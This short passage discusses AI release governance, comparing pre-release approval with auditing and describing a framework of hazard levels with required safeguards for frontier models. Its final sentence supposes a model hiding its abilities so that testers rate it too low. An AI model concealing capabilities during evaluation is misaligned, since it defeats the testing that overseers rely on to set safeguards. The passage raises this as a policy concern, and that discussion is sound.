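Requiring approval before release is the best answer to irreversible harm, but it depends on measurement more than any other position does, because an official must eventually approve or reject a release, while an auditor can describe the uncertainty at length. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* tries to avoid this problem with a scale of hazard levels, each with its own required safeguards. This seems more achievable than a scale of safety, because testers can often show that a model has a dangerous ability even when they can't show that it will never use it. The scale would still need a threshold for each level, and testers could rate a model too low if it hid its abilities.
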